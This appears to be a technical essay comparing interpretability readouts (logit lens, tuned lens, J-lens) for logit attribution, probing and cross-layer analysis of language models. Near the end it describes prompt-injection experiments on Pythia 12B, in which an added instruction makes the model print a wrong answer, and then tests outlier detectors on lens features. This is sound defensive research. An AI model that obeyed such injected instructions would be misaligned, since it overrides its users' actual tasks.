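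The J-lens doesn't solve the problem of read directions. J_ℓ carries a change forward, so it is the right kind of map for what a component writes, but a read direction would still need the inverse transpose of J_ℓ. That inverse would be very unreliable in early layers, because Gurnee and colleagues found that the J-lens's token directions there occupy only a small part of the available dimensions.

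The distinction between read and write directions matters for Gurnee and colleagues' own analysis of weights. The J-lens assigns each token a vector, a row of W_UJ_ℓ, which is a read direction because the lens compares it with the hidden state. Gurnee and colleagues also used these vectors as write directions, passing them through the next layer's MLP. In the middle layers, the output was about ten times as large as for random directions, whereas the output vectors of individual neurons gave a ratio near 1. Stretching the coordinates would alter these ratios, because it changes read and write directions in opposite ways. However, features from sparse autoencoders are write directions, and the MLP most amplified those most closely aligned with the J-lens vectors, so the finding probably doesn't depend on using a read direction for writing.

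They used the weights of attention heads in a similar way, selecting the 1% of middle-layer heads that best passed J-lens vectors along without scrambling them. They then switched those heads off and tested whether the model could report a concept that researchers had inserted into its hidden states. The rate of correct reports fell from 0.54 to 0.09, while switching off the same number of random heads in the same layers did not lower it. The selection treated the vectors as write directions, but the ablation did not, so the ablation is good evidence that selecting heads by their weights found ones that matter for this task.

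## Does a better readout change logit attribution?

Putting a component's output through the tuned lens changes what logit attribution measures rather than correcting it. Direct logit attribution already measures exactly how much of a token's final score comes straight from a component's output, without the help of any later component. The tuned lens adds an estimate of what the later layers will do with that output. A researcher can want either number, but the two are hard to combine.

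### Deriving the attribution

If c_1, c_2 and so on are the token embedding and the component outputs that make up the residual stream, then

h_final = Σ_i c_i.

Many recent models normalise this sum with RMSNorm, a simpler version of layer normalisation. It divides the vector by σ, the root mean square of its entries, and multiplies each entry by a learned gain. If u_t is token t's column of W_U with the gains multiplied in, the token's logit is

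logit_t = h_final·u_t / σ = Σ_i (c_i·u_t / σ).

Each term of the last sum is one component's attribution. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, which is linear, and may add a constant, which becomes a separate term.

The split works only if σ is treated as a fixed number, although σ depends on every component. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) sets σ to its value from the model's ordinary run, which is still normal practice. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) compares a component's output on a sentence with its output on the negated sentence, using σ from the original sentence for both.

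McGrath and colleagues also show what the attribution means causally. The direct effect of a component is the change in the logit when we replace its output and hold every other component's output fixed. With σ fixed too, replacing c_i with c_i′ changes the logit by

(c_i′ − c_i)·u_t / σ.

If c_i′ is zero, this is the negative of the attribution. The total effect is the change in the logit when we replace the output and let all the later layers recompute their outputs. Researchers measure it by ablation, which means removing or replacing the output during a run.

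The direct path has no error for a translator to correct. Layers only add to the residual stream, so c_i reaches the unembedding unchanged, even if later layers have added other vectors that cancel it. Drift between layers makes W_U unreliable for judging how layer 6 uses a layer-5 vector, but it doesn't affect this calculation.

The fixed scale is an approximation if we want to know the effect of removing something. *Surrogate Fidelity* measured the error by deleting sentences from prompts. Rescaling changed the final scores by 6.0 to 16.2% as much as the direct effect did, and it opposed the direct effect in about half the cases.

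### What translation adds

Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions, there is no normalisation, and the target token's logit is the first coordinate. A component writes (0.5, 2). A later MLP adds 0.3 times the second coordinate to the first, so it writes (0.6, 0), and the final logit is 1.1.

Direct attribution gives the component 0.5. A translator that has learned the MLP's behaviour turns (0.5, 2) into (1.1, 2), so the translated attribution is 1.1. (As with weights, this leaves out the translator's constant b.)

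| | Component read directly | Component read through the translator |
|---|---|---|
| Component | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Later MLP | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Sum | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Actual logit | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The translated attributions add up to too much because they count the MLP's 0.6 twice, once as the component's indirect effect and once as the MLP's own contribution. They also change the ranking, putting the component ahead of the MLP, which comes first under direct attribution.

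The 1.1 correctly measures the component's total effect, because removing the component would leave the MLP with nothing to copy and lower the logit from 1.1 to 0. But total effects don't add up to the logit either. Removing the MLP alone would lower the logit by 0.6, so the two total effects sum to 1.7.

However, the translator gives the total effect only when the later layers behave as they do on average. On a text where the MLP copies nothing, the component's total effect is 0.5, but the translated attribution is still 1.1. The estimate can also include tokens that the component's output predicts but does not affect, since the translator learns from correlations.

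We could avoid the double counting by crediting each layer with the change it makes to the tuned lens's prediction. In the example, the prediction rises from 0 to 1.1 when the component writes and stays there when the MLP writes, so the component gets 1.1 and the MLP gets 0. These credits add up to the logit. But on the text where the MLP copies nothing, the component still gets 1.1 and the MLP gets −0.6. The credit measures how far a layer departs from what the translator predicted, which differs from what most people mean by a contribution.

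*Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) follows indirect effects on a particular text instead of averaging them. It starts from the ordinary direct attributions and divides each component's credit among the earlier components that supplied its input, repeating this back to the embeddings. In the example, the MLP's 0.6 would pass to the component, raising its total from 0.5 to 1.1. On the text where the MLP copies nothing, there would be no credit to pass back, and the component would keep 0.5.

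*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) also follows particular paths. If an MLP affects the output through a later attention head, the method multiplies the MLP's output by that head's value-output matrix before applying the unembedding. The paper argues that applying the unembedding directly to such an MLP's output captures a side effect and gives an "illusory" interpretation. It adds that many components work by changing which tokens a later head attends to. A tuned lens doesn't help much with these components because it applies one fixed map to the hidden state at one position.

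### Erasure and self-repair

Attribution and ablation often disagree, though they would roughly agree if most components acted mainly through the direct path. McGrath and colleagues describe two simple mechanisms that can cause this disagreement. In both, a component writes x, which in an ordinary run equals a quantity u that depends on the text. In erasure, a later layer writes −x, which cancels x. In self-repair, a later layer writes nothing if x is present, but writes u if x is missing.

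Removing the component makes no difference to the output in either case. A translator fitted to ordinary runs, though, would treat the two differently.

| Mechanism | Direct attribution | Translated attribution | Change in output if the component is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | x | 0 | 0 |
| Self-repair | x | x | 0 |

Erasure happens in every run, so the translator can learn that later layers remove the direction. The backup in self-repair appears only after an intervention, and the translator's training includes no interventions. A tuned lens could therefore reveal erasure, at least when it is regular, but not this kind of self-repair.

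McGrath and colleagues found both mechanisms in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated each attention and MLP layer by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. For most prompts and layers, ablation showed smaller effects than attribution. They had expected larger ones, since removing a layer should also disrupt the layers that rely on it. Outside the late layers, the two measures were poorly correlated.

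In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the correct answer. Late MLPs had been lowering the answer's logit, and they lowered it less once the ablated layer no longer raised it. Around the middle of the network, these responses together made up for about 70% of the drop in the answer's logit.

Replacement by other attention layers mattered more in the earlier layers, while by layer 23 of 32 almost all of the response came from the late MLPs erasing less. McGrath and colleagues used the model's own unembedding throughout. I expect a tuned lens would have shrunk the attributions around layer 23, where the erasure is regular and close to linear, and missed much of the replacement by attention in earlier layers.

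Rushing and Nanda looked for the same effect in single attention heads and on ordinary text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and defined

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE,

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 directly and the logit falls by only 0.2 without it, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They ran this on a million tokens for Pythia-1B and found self-repair in many heads, particularly in later layers, as well as in other model families.

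Later components rarely compensated fully for the missing head, and the amount of compensation varied a great deal from token to token. On some tokens they overcompensated, so the correct token's score rose when the head was removed. One head in layer 20 of Pythia-410M had sizeable direct effects, but these had no clear relation to the result of ablation. A translator multiplies a given direction by the same matrix on every text, so it could not reproduce this variation even if it got the average right.

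Part of the self-repair came from the normalisation. Removing a head's output usually makes the residual stream shorter, so the final LayerNorm divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. If S and S′ are the scales before and after,

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1)·logit + (S/S′)·ΔDE.

With a logit of 15, a direct effect of 0.5 and a scale ratio of only 1.02, the change is 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. More than half of the head's direct effect appears to have been repaired, even though no other component has compensated for it.

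Rushing and Nanda estimate that, on the tokens where a head's direct effect is largest, normalisation offsets around 30% of that effect on average. Elsewhere in the paper they give 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity, and they regard the figure as a rough indication. A tuned lens would not have revealed this mechanism. In Pythia-160M, only the normalisation and the unembedding follow the last layer's heads, so a translator has no later layer to estimate. Direct and translated attribution are therefore the same for those heads, and ablation still gives a different result.

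Rushing and Nanda traced another part of the self-repair, the late MLPs' erasure, to small sets of neurons. In Llama-7B, the most active of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But which neurons mattered depended on the text. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens examined. A translator might learn the average amount of erasure, but not which text triggers it.

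### A head that layer 2 erases

The best case for a tuned lens is GELU-4L, a small model with four layers and a 512-dimensional residual stream. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) followed the output of one first-layer head, L0H2, through the network. They used the projection ratio a·b/‖b‖² to measure how much of the head's output b remained in a later state a. The ratio is 1 if all of b remains and 0 if none does.

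The ratio stayed near 1 until the attention heads of layer 2 (the third layer, counting from zero), then dropped close to 0. Six of the eight heads in that layer wrote in the opposite direction to L0H2 and together removed 90.7% of its output. When the researchers kept L0H2's output out of these heads' value inputs, the ratio after the layer was 0.91 instead of 0.12, so most of the erasure depended on the heads reading that output.

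In direct attribution, this appears as two large contributions with opposite signs. Janiak and colleagues compared L0H2's contribution to the gap between the model's top two tokens with the contribution of the erasure, across 30 samples of training text. The correlation was −0.702, and the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of L0H2's apparent contribution on average. This is lower than the projection ratio of 90.7% because it measures the effect on particular pairs of tokens rather than on the whole vector.

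They then wrote prompts on which the attribution would mislead. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model predicts "bottom" ahead of "top", and L0H2 gets a direct attribution in favour of "bottom". They fed the heads unrelated text on this prompt and three others. L0H2's attribution hardly changed, while the heads with the highest attributions lost much of theirs. L0H2's output happened to favour "bottom" whatever the text was about.

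In the causal terms used by McGrath and colleagues, L0H2 does contribute directly to these predictions, but its contribution has little to do with the prompt and later heads cancel most of it. Janiak and colleagues' conclusion that L0H2 makes no direct contribution is therefore not quite right in those terms.

A tuned lens might have revealed the cancellation, because it happens regularly and a linear map can shrink a direction that layer 2 always removes. But if L0H2 writes nearly the same vector on every text, the translator fits the training data equally well whether it accounts for the erasure by shrinking that direction in its matrix A or by subtracting a fixed amount in its constant b. Translated attribution leaves out b, so it would be as misleading as direct attribution if the correction went into b.

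A simpler fix, which needs no lens, is to use McGrath and colleagues' formula for the direct effect. It subtracts the component's attribution under a replacement output, a term they describe as typically negligible. For L0H2, this term is nearly as large as the original attribution, so the difference is close to zero and the head no longer appears in the explanation.

### How common is cancellation?

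L0H2 is one head in a tiny model, GELU-4L, but layers in larger models also cancel part of what earlier layers write. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the outputs of different layers on about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, neighbouring layers tended to write in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If the two outputs have equal length, the second layer removes about a fifth of what the first wrote. The effect was strongest in the first two thirds of the network and absent from GPT-2, the model on which researchers developed many of the methods for reading components through the unembedding.

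The correction responds to the previous layer. When Patrawala and colleagues doubled a layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly. The correction is also selective. Of the most prominent directions in a layer's output, the next layer cancelled some almost completely and strengthened others by about half.

A translator could learn this pattern if later layers always did the same thing to the same directions. Patrawala and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that a layer promotes several candidates and the next layer uses the context to remove the wrong ones. In their example of the token "202" in "1,808,202", a layer might promote "hundred", "thousand" and "million". If the next layer kept each candidate a third of the time, a translator would give all three about a third of their original strength. That matches the average but is wrong on every individual text, where the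 next layer keeps one candidate at full strength and removes the other two.

Cancellation also affects how many components seem to matter. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026), a single-author preprint covering 18 models, found that the contributions against the predicted token typically add up to seven times the net contribution in its favour. If the net is 1, some components together raise the score by 8 and others together lower it by 7. When Oskin measured contributions by absolute size, explaining one prediction took between 3,000 and 200,000 components. Measuring against the net reduced this to dozens. Both counts used the ordinary unembedding, so changing the counting method made far more difference here than most changes of lens could.

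### Would the rankings change?

A limited search found no studies from 2025 or 2026 that computed component attributions with both readouts and compared the rankings. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) is typical of existing comparisons. It ranks the attention heads and MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B by several methods, including activation size and gradients, and checks each ranking by ablating the top components. The methods it lists do not include a tuned lens.

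Oskin reports the closest evidence that the choice of readout can change a result about components. The test was whether one component's output feeds another component in a later layer. When Oskin scored the writing component through the unembedding and the reading component in its own layer's coordinates, the scores had a correlation of −0.02. When both were scored in the reading component's coordinates, the correlation was 0.28. This shows that a mismatched readout can hide a real connection in the middle of the network. However, the result concerns links between components rather than contributions to a logit, and the coordinates came from average hidden states for each token, not from a trained translator.

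Mathematically, a tuned lens could change how logit attribution ranks components, both within a layer and between layers. The translated attribution of a component c is c·(Aᵀu_t), so every component in a layer is compared with the same adjusted token direction. If A only shrank that direction, the components in the layer would keep their order, but their attributions would all shrink by the same factor relative to those in other layers. The order within the layer could change only if A rotated the token direction.

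Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens's matrix does almost nothing in the early layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so translation should barely change the order of components there. But direct attribution leaves out the most in early layers. In Chinchilla, ablating these layers had large total effects, although their direct effects were almost zero. If the two models are alike in this respect, a tuned lens would change attribution least in the layers where the indirect effects are largest.

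Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so even a substantial error in each one's estimated effect may not change which of them belong in an explanation. For example, a head that contributes 4 would still rank above one that contributes 0.5 if later layers cancelled half of the larger contribution. The components most likely to enter or leave the explanation are those near the cut-off and those, like L0H2, whose contribution later layers remove almost entirely.

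## Does a better readout change what probes find?

Translating a hidden state doesn't change what an ordinary linear probe can predict from it, as long as the translator's matrix A is invertible. Every linear probe on the hidden state h then has an equivalent on the translated state Ah + b that makes the same prediction on every text. Results can still change if a researcher restricts the probe's weights, trains it on few examples, or interprets its direction as well as its accuracy.

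### The equivalent probe

Suppose a probe computes the score w·h + c. Its direction w is a read direction, which translates to A⁻ᵀw, so on the translated state z = Ah + b the same score is

w·h + c = (A⁻ᵀw)·z + (c − w·A⁻¹b).

The right-hand side is a linear probe on z. The two probes give the same score to every state, so they make the same errors. The argument also applies to a neural-network probe whose first layer is an unrestricted linear map, because that layer can absorb A⁻¹.

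Converting a linear probe on the translated state z into one on h doesn't require an inverse, because v·z + d equals (Aᵀv)·h + (v·b + d). A translator therefore can't make anything linearly decodable that wasn't already, and it loses information only if A has no inverse.

### What can still change

Many probes are trained with a penalty on large weights, which stops them from fitting noise. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) fits its probes with a penalty on the squared length of w. For the equivalent probe on translated states, the penalty is on the squared length of A⁻ᵀw. Unless A is a rotation, a probe with a small penalty on the original states may have a large one on the translated states, or the reverse.

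Suppose a linear probe is trained to predict u + v, where u and v are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The hidden state is (u, 0.1v), and the translator multiplies the second coordinate by 10. Training minimises the average squared error plus 0.1 times the squared length of the probe's weight vector w, so each weight is the coordinate's covariance with the target divided by the sum of the coordinate's variance and 0.1.

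| State given to the probe | Prediction without penalty | Prediction with penalty | Variance explained with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, (u, 0.1v) | u + v | 0.91u + 0.09v | 58% |
| Translated, (u, v) | u + v | 0.91u + 0.91v | 99% |

The original state already contained v, but the penalty kept the probe from using it. A researcher who saw only the last column might wrongly conclude that the translator had uncovered v.

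Standardising each coordinate to the same spread, as *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States* does, would remove the difference in this example. It wouldn't in general, because a real translator also mixes coordinates, and the mixtures have different spreads from the originals.

Small datasets cause a similar problem. A hidden state in Qwen3-8B has 4,096 entries, so with a few hundred labelled examples, many different probes will usually fit the training data perfectly. Which one training produces depends on the coordinates. A translator that enlarges the directions most useful for predicting the next token might improve probes for properties related to the output and worsen probes for other properties.

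Cosine similarities change even without a penalty. Let A multiply the first coordinate by 4, and take the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.71. If they are probe directions, they transform by A⁻ᵀ and their similarity falls to 0.24. If they are differences between the average states of two classes, they transform by A and it rises to 0.97. Cosine similarity can be a poor guide in the original coordinates too. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) studied function vectors, which are average differences that make a model perform a task when added to its hidden state. Nadaf found that, after controlling for the task, cosine similarity between vectors from different prompt templates explained at most an additional 1.1% of the variance in how well they transferred.

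The words nearest to a probe direction can change for the same reason, while its predictions stay the same.

Translation may help a probe trained at one layer work at another. If the residual stream rotates 90 degrees between layers 5 and 15, a probe trained at layer 5 will read the wrong direction at layer 15. A probe trained on translated layer-5 states should keep working on translated layer-15 states. However, the translators' training rewards aligning only the directions that help predict the output, so a probe for some other property may not transfer.

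Finally, A can be invertible and still come close to losing information. If it shrinks a direction a thousandfold, the equivalent probe needs a weight a thousand times larger, which a penalty on large weights will discourage, and rounding may erase the signal before the probe reads it. *LatentLens* writes A as I + W. In this form, A is guaranteed to be invertible if the largest singular value of W is below 1.

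### The tuned lens is also a probe

Belrose and colleagues describe a translator followed by the unembedding as a probe, and *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) discusses both lenses under the heading of linear probes. The main difference from an ordinary probe is that the tuned lens learns to reproduce the model's own output instead of a researcher's labels. If the model represents a property but doesn't express it in its next token, capturing that property won't lower the translator's training loss. A probe may then decode the property easily even though the lens shows no sign of it.

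Counting seems to be such a property. In *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, Garcia (2026) asked Qwen3-8B how many times an animal appeared in a passage. A linear probe explained about 99% of the variance in the true count in most layers. But when Garcia restricted the model's answer to the nine digits, it was right only 13.7% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. At the last layer, the logit lens typically ranked the correct digit around 55,000th of about 152,000 tokens. A perfectly trained tuned lens would do no better there, because it would reproduce the model's output, which lacks the count.

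The 99% probably overstates how well the model represents the count. The probe's input was an average of the hidden states at the positions where the animal was mentioned, so Garcia had already located the items for it. The probe also explained 98% of the variance at layer 0, where the model has done very little processing, so it may have relied on cues that correlate with the count. Retraining only the unembedding columns for the nine digits gives a better estimate. This amounts to fitting a linear probe at the position where the model answers, and it raised accuracy to 60.7%. The count is therefore partly available there, in directions that the original unembedding doesn't use.

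Nadaf's results also suggest that better readouts through the unembedding still miss some answers. In 14 combinations of task and model, adding a function vector produced correct answers although the logit lens could not find the answer at any layer. Adding translators let the lens find the answer in only one of the 14. These translators were weaker than standard ones because they could rescale and shift each coordinate but not mix coordinates. They also learned to match the final hidden state instead of the output distribution. In a follow-up on ten cases, a two-layer neural-network probe trained on correct answers succeeded in five.

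Such comparisons change both the target and the kind of map. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) inserts a small neural network before the unembedding, trains it on the correct tokens, and interprets a large gain over the logit lens as a sign of nonlinear encoding. But the network could also gain by undoing a rotation, which is linear. Comparing the network with an affine map trained on the same tokens would separate the two explanations.

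### A probe and a tuned lens on the same questions

In *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) used both readouts to check whether models' written reasoning matched their internal reasoning. One question asks for the mother of Hailey Bieber's spouse. The intermediate answer, or bridge, is Justin Bieber. They looked for it in the hidden states at the last token of "Hailey Bieber", both in the question and in the first step of the model's reasoning.

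They trained linear probes on one-step questions, such as who Hailey Bieber's spouse is, to predict the first token of the answer, and used the best layer from the middle third of the network. The tuned lens analysis used every layer and counted the bridge as present if its first token ranked in the top 100 at any of them. The lens needed no labelled questions, but its training was less suited to finding the bridge, because the token that follows "Hailey Bieber" in a question is unlikely to be her husband's name.

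Hong and colleagues then scored how well the detected bridges agreed with the ones in the written reasoning. A score of 1 means perfect agreement.

| Model | Linear probe | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.511 | 0.390 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.467 | 0.513 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.448 | 0.450 |

Qwen3-8B's reasoning appears the most faithful of the three models' with the probe but the least faithful with the tuned lens. Its two scores differ by much more than the variation between runs, which was about 0.01. The ranking of the models therefore depends on the readout, though this may be due to the different layers and thresholds as well as the different training targets. The scores measure agreement with the written reasoning, so they don't show how often the probe and the lens agreed with each other.

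The paper's main conclusion still held with the tuned lens. Hong and colleagues trained each model in three ways to make its reasoning match its internal states, and agreement rose in all nine cases under both readouts. For Qwen3-8B, the largest gain was 0.201 with the probe and 0.094 with the tuned lens. The probe's larger gain is unsurprising, since the training used the probe's detections as its reference.

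### Objections to probes

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang checked whether probes were learning the task themselves by training the same kind of probe on a control task, in which every word has a random label. The probe can succeed at this only by memorising. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 95% on parts of speech and 65% on random labels is better evidence that the representations encode parts of speech than one that scores 97% and 92%.

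In Nadaf's experiments, when the task was to name an object's colour, the neural-network probes put the correct colour in their top ten more than 82% of the time. Nadaf rejected six of these results based on the control task, because a probe can do well just by favouring the most common colours.

Memorisation is less of a concern for the tuned lens, which is trained on tens of millions of tokens and performs well on new text. But a translator at an early layer may still learn to predict an answer that the model computes only later, and the usual control task doesn't test for this. A lens trained on an untrained model would be a different kind of baseline.

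Even a highly selective probe doesn't show that the model uses what the probe finds. To test this, Elazar and colleagues, in *Amnesic Probing* (2021), removed a property from the hidden states until no linear probe could recover it, then measured how the model's predictions changed. In BERT, probing accuracy did not correlate with the effect of removal. The tuned lens faces the same objection, since it may also decode information the model doesn't use. Belrose and colleagues' search for influential directions extends this kind of test from one direction to many.

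Translation can change the result of an erasure even though it doesn't change the probe. For example, the hidden state (3, 2) has a score of 5 along the probe direction (1, 1), and the smallest change that reduces the score to zero gives (0.5, −0.5). If A multiplies the first coordinate by 4, making the smallest change in the translated coordinates and converting back gives about (2.7, −2.7). The probe scores both states as zero, but the model may respond to them very differently. Researchers should therefore report the coordinates in which they minimized the change.

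*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States* uses an intervention to test whether a model uses the information in a hidden state. It moves the state from a written chain of reasoning into a run where the model answers directly, then labels the state by whether the answer becomes correct. The answer became correct for 17% of states in Llama 3.1 8B and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B. The label describes a real effect of the whole state, but the direction the probe learns may only correlate with that effect.

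Belinkov's review, *Probing Classifiers* (2022), discusses these problems and adds that a probe can find only properties that someone has thought to label. The tuned lens largely avoids this limitation, because a researcher can read its word lists without choosing a property first, but it can show only what single tokens can express.

### Predicting whether an answer is correct

In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) compared the two lenses as sources of features for a classifier that predicted whether a model's answer was correct. The questions came from TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. At each layer and token position, they used a lens to compute the entropy of the predicted distribution, the rank and log probability of the token the model produced, and whether that token was among the most probable ones. They gave these numbers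 to the classifier, a random forest, which combines many decision trees. They ran the tuned lens on only three Llama models because no one had published tuned lenses for the others.

The table shows the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5.

| Model | TriviaQA: logit / tuned | MMLU: logit / tuned |
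|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.790 / 0.782 | 0.798 / 0.770 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.847 / 0.846 | 0.771 / 0.752 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.835 / 0.829 | 0.767 / 0.760 |

The logit lens did slightly better than the tuned lens in all six comparisons, and in accuracy too. But the differences are small, and Liu and colleagues don't test whether they are significant. When they trained a separate classifier for each layer on TriviaQA, neither lens was consistently better.

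They suggest that the tuned lens didn't help because an affine map adds no predictive information. That is true of the information in the hidden state, but it doesn't explain the result, because entropy and rank are nonlinear summaries and a translator can change how much of that information they capture. The experiment could therefore have found different scores for the two lenses. Some of the similarity was to be expected, though, because the most important features in their logit lens analysis came from the final layer, where the two lenses should be almost identical.

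Random forests trained directly on hidden states aren't covered by the invariance argument either. A decision tree usually splits on one coordinate at a time, so mixing the coordinates, as a translator does, could change the trees. Rescaling the coordinates makes no difference, and Liu and colleagues found that standardising them had virtually no effect. On TriviaQA, these classifiers scored only 0.63 to 0.65 for the three Llama models, but they used a single layer and the first answer token, whereas the lens features covered every layer. The lower scores therefore don't show that either lens adds information to the hidden state.

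## When does changing the lens change the story told across layers?

Researchers built both lenses to follow a prediction through the layers of a running model, so they have most often swapped one lens for the other in this kind of analysis. Broad patterns have stayed the same, such as misleading examples having less effect in early layers. Results that depend on the exact layer at which one answer overtakes another have changed, and two correlations changed sign. The largest differences are in intermediate steps, because a lens trained to predict the final answer can hide a concept that the model works out before reaching that answer.

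### Patterns that survived

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi and colleagues (2023) gave language models a few worked examples with wrong answers, followed by a new question. They read the intermediate layers with the logit lens and found that predictions from earlier layers were often less affected by the wrong examples than the final output was.

The logit lens predicts too poorly on BLOOM and GPT-Neo for this experiment, so Belrose and colleagues, including Halawi, repeated it with the tuned lens on BLOOM 560M and two sizes of GPT-Neo. With wrong examples in the prompt, accuracy peaked at 0.40 to 0.45 in an early layer and fell to chance by the last layer.

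This result extends the finding to new models, so it doesn't show whether the original models would have given the same numbers under the tuned lens. It is still good evidence for the general pattern, because training biases the tuned lens towards the model's final answer. That answer is often wrong here, so a lens that produced it too early would have hidden the effect. However, the translators were trained on ordinary text, which contains few sets of deliberately false examples, so they had little chance to learn that such examples lead to false answers. The peak is also the best of many layers, so some of its modest height could be luck.

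*Surrogate Fidelity* deleted sentences from prompts and used two measures to compare how five open models responded at each layer. The prompts came from 500 questions in BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The models agreed well on how far a deletion moved the hidden state, with an r² of about 0.65 to 0.85 across most of the network. They agreed much less on how far it moved the answer, as read by the logit lens. The r² for the answer stayed below about 0.08 for the first 55% of the layers, rose sharply between 55% and 70%, and reached about 0.40 at the end.

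The researchers saw no sign that the choice of lens had much effect on the low agreement between models at early layers. They tested this because the unembedding might misread early layers in every model. The measured effects on the answer would then be mostly noise, and noise from different models wouldn't correlate. They trained translators on other BoolQ questions and tested them on 100 held-out prompts, with 569 sentence deletions. They used one random seed, a small number of depths and a different training budget for each model, so they could have missed a small shift. But the result is evidence against the idea that an affine map could have recovered the missing agreement.

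Another result from the same study is less likely to hold under the tuned lens. Under the logit lens, the predicted distribution came within 0.1 nats of the final one only in the last one to three layers. The tuned lens is trained to reduce this divergence, so its predictions should come within 0.1 nats at least as early, and probably earlier.

### The layer at which a prediction settles

Belrose and colleagues define a question's prediction depth as the number of layers after which the model's top answer stops changing. The answer to an easy question should settle early. They compared prediction depth with the training step after which the model's final answer stops changing. If both measure difficulty, they should correlate.

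The test used Pythia 12B, which has 143 evenly spaced training checkpoints. For each question, the researchers found the training step from the checkpoints and measured the prediction depth in the finished model, once with each lens. The table gives the Spearman correlations. The differences are calculated from the published values.

| Task | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
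| QQP | −0.340 | 0.585 | +0.925 |
| QNLI | −0.099 | 0.409 | +0.508 |
| SST-2 | 0.292 | 0.555 | +0.263 |
| LogiQA | 0.277 | 0.498 | +0.221 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.500 | 0.577 | +0.077 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.485 | 0.547 | +0.062 |
| PiQA | 0.620 | 0.660 | +0.040 |
| SciQ | 0.505 | 0.530 | +0.025 |
| WinoGrande | 0.537 | 0.517 | −0.020 |
| MNLI | 0.435 | 0.395 | −0.040 |
| RTE | 0.347 | 0.156 | −0.191 |

On QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing, questions learned late in training appear to settle in earlier layers under the logit lens but in later layers under the tuned lens. The correlation between when a question is learned and the layer where it settles also changes sign on QNLI, which asks whether a sentence answers a question. These two tasks account for about three quarters of the tuned lens's total advantage. Without them, its average correlation is 0.49, compared with 0.44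 for the logit lens.

A fixed bias toward one answer could explain why the correlation between training step and depth changes sign. Suppose the logit lens adds 2 to the score of "no" at every layer but the last. Questions whose final answer is "no" will then appear to settle at the first layer, and those whose final answer is "yes" will appear to settle at the last. Suppose also that the model answered "yes" to everything early in training and learned to answer "no" later. The "yes" questions will then have the earliest training steps and the greatest depths, which produces a negative correlation unrelated to difficulty. The tuned lens's constant term could remove this bias.

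Three of the four largest gains fit this explanation, because QQP, QNLI and SST-2 (which asks whether a film review is positive) each have two fixed answers. But the explanation is incomplete at best, because the logit lens did better on RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another and also has two fixed answers.

A higher correlation doesn't prove that the tuned lens measures depth correctly. In early layers, a tuned lens may favour whichever answer the model gives most often. Early checkpoints may do the same, because a model can learn how common each answer is before it learns to tell the questions apart. Questions with the common answer would then have a low depth and an early training step, and the two measures would correlate even if neither tracked difficulty. Calculating the correlation separately for each final answer would remove this effect.

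Pythia 12B answered only 40.4% of MNLI questions and 21.4% of LogiQA questions correctly. This is close to chance, since MNLI has three possible answers and LogiQA has four. On such tasks, the layer at which the answer settles may reflect the model's bias toward certain answers more than how it solves the problem.

### Detecting prompt injections

A prompt injection is text that tries to make a model ignore its instructions. Belrose and colleagues expected an injected prompt to leave an unusual trace across the layers. They ran Pythia 12B on nine tasks, with and without an added instruction to print a particular wrong answer. At each layer, they recorded the log probability the lens gave each possible answer, then passed the whole sequence to an outlier detector trained only on normal prompts.

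They tried two standard outlier detectors. An isolation forest splits the data at random, one number at a time, and flags cases that take few splits to separate from the rest. Local outlier factor (LOF) flags cases that lie further from their neighbours than those neighbours lie from one another. The baseline uses no lens and measures how unusual the middle layer's hidden state is. The scores are areas under the ROC curve.

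| Task | Isolation forest: logit / tuned | LOF: logit / tuned | No lens | Accuracy: normal / injected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 0.53 / 0.59 | 0.59 / 0.73 | 0.73 | 72.8% / 31.7% |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.73 / 0.71 | 0.80 / 0.81 | 0.57 | 43.5% / 24.7% |
| BoolQ | 0.89 / 0.99 | 0.61 / 1.00 | 1.00 | 67.1% / 0.0% |
| MC TACO | 0.68 / 0.74 | 0.55 / 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.40 / 0.06 (F1) |
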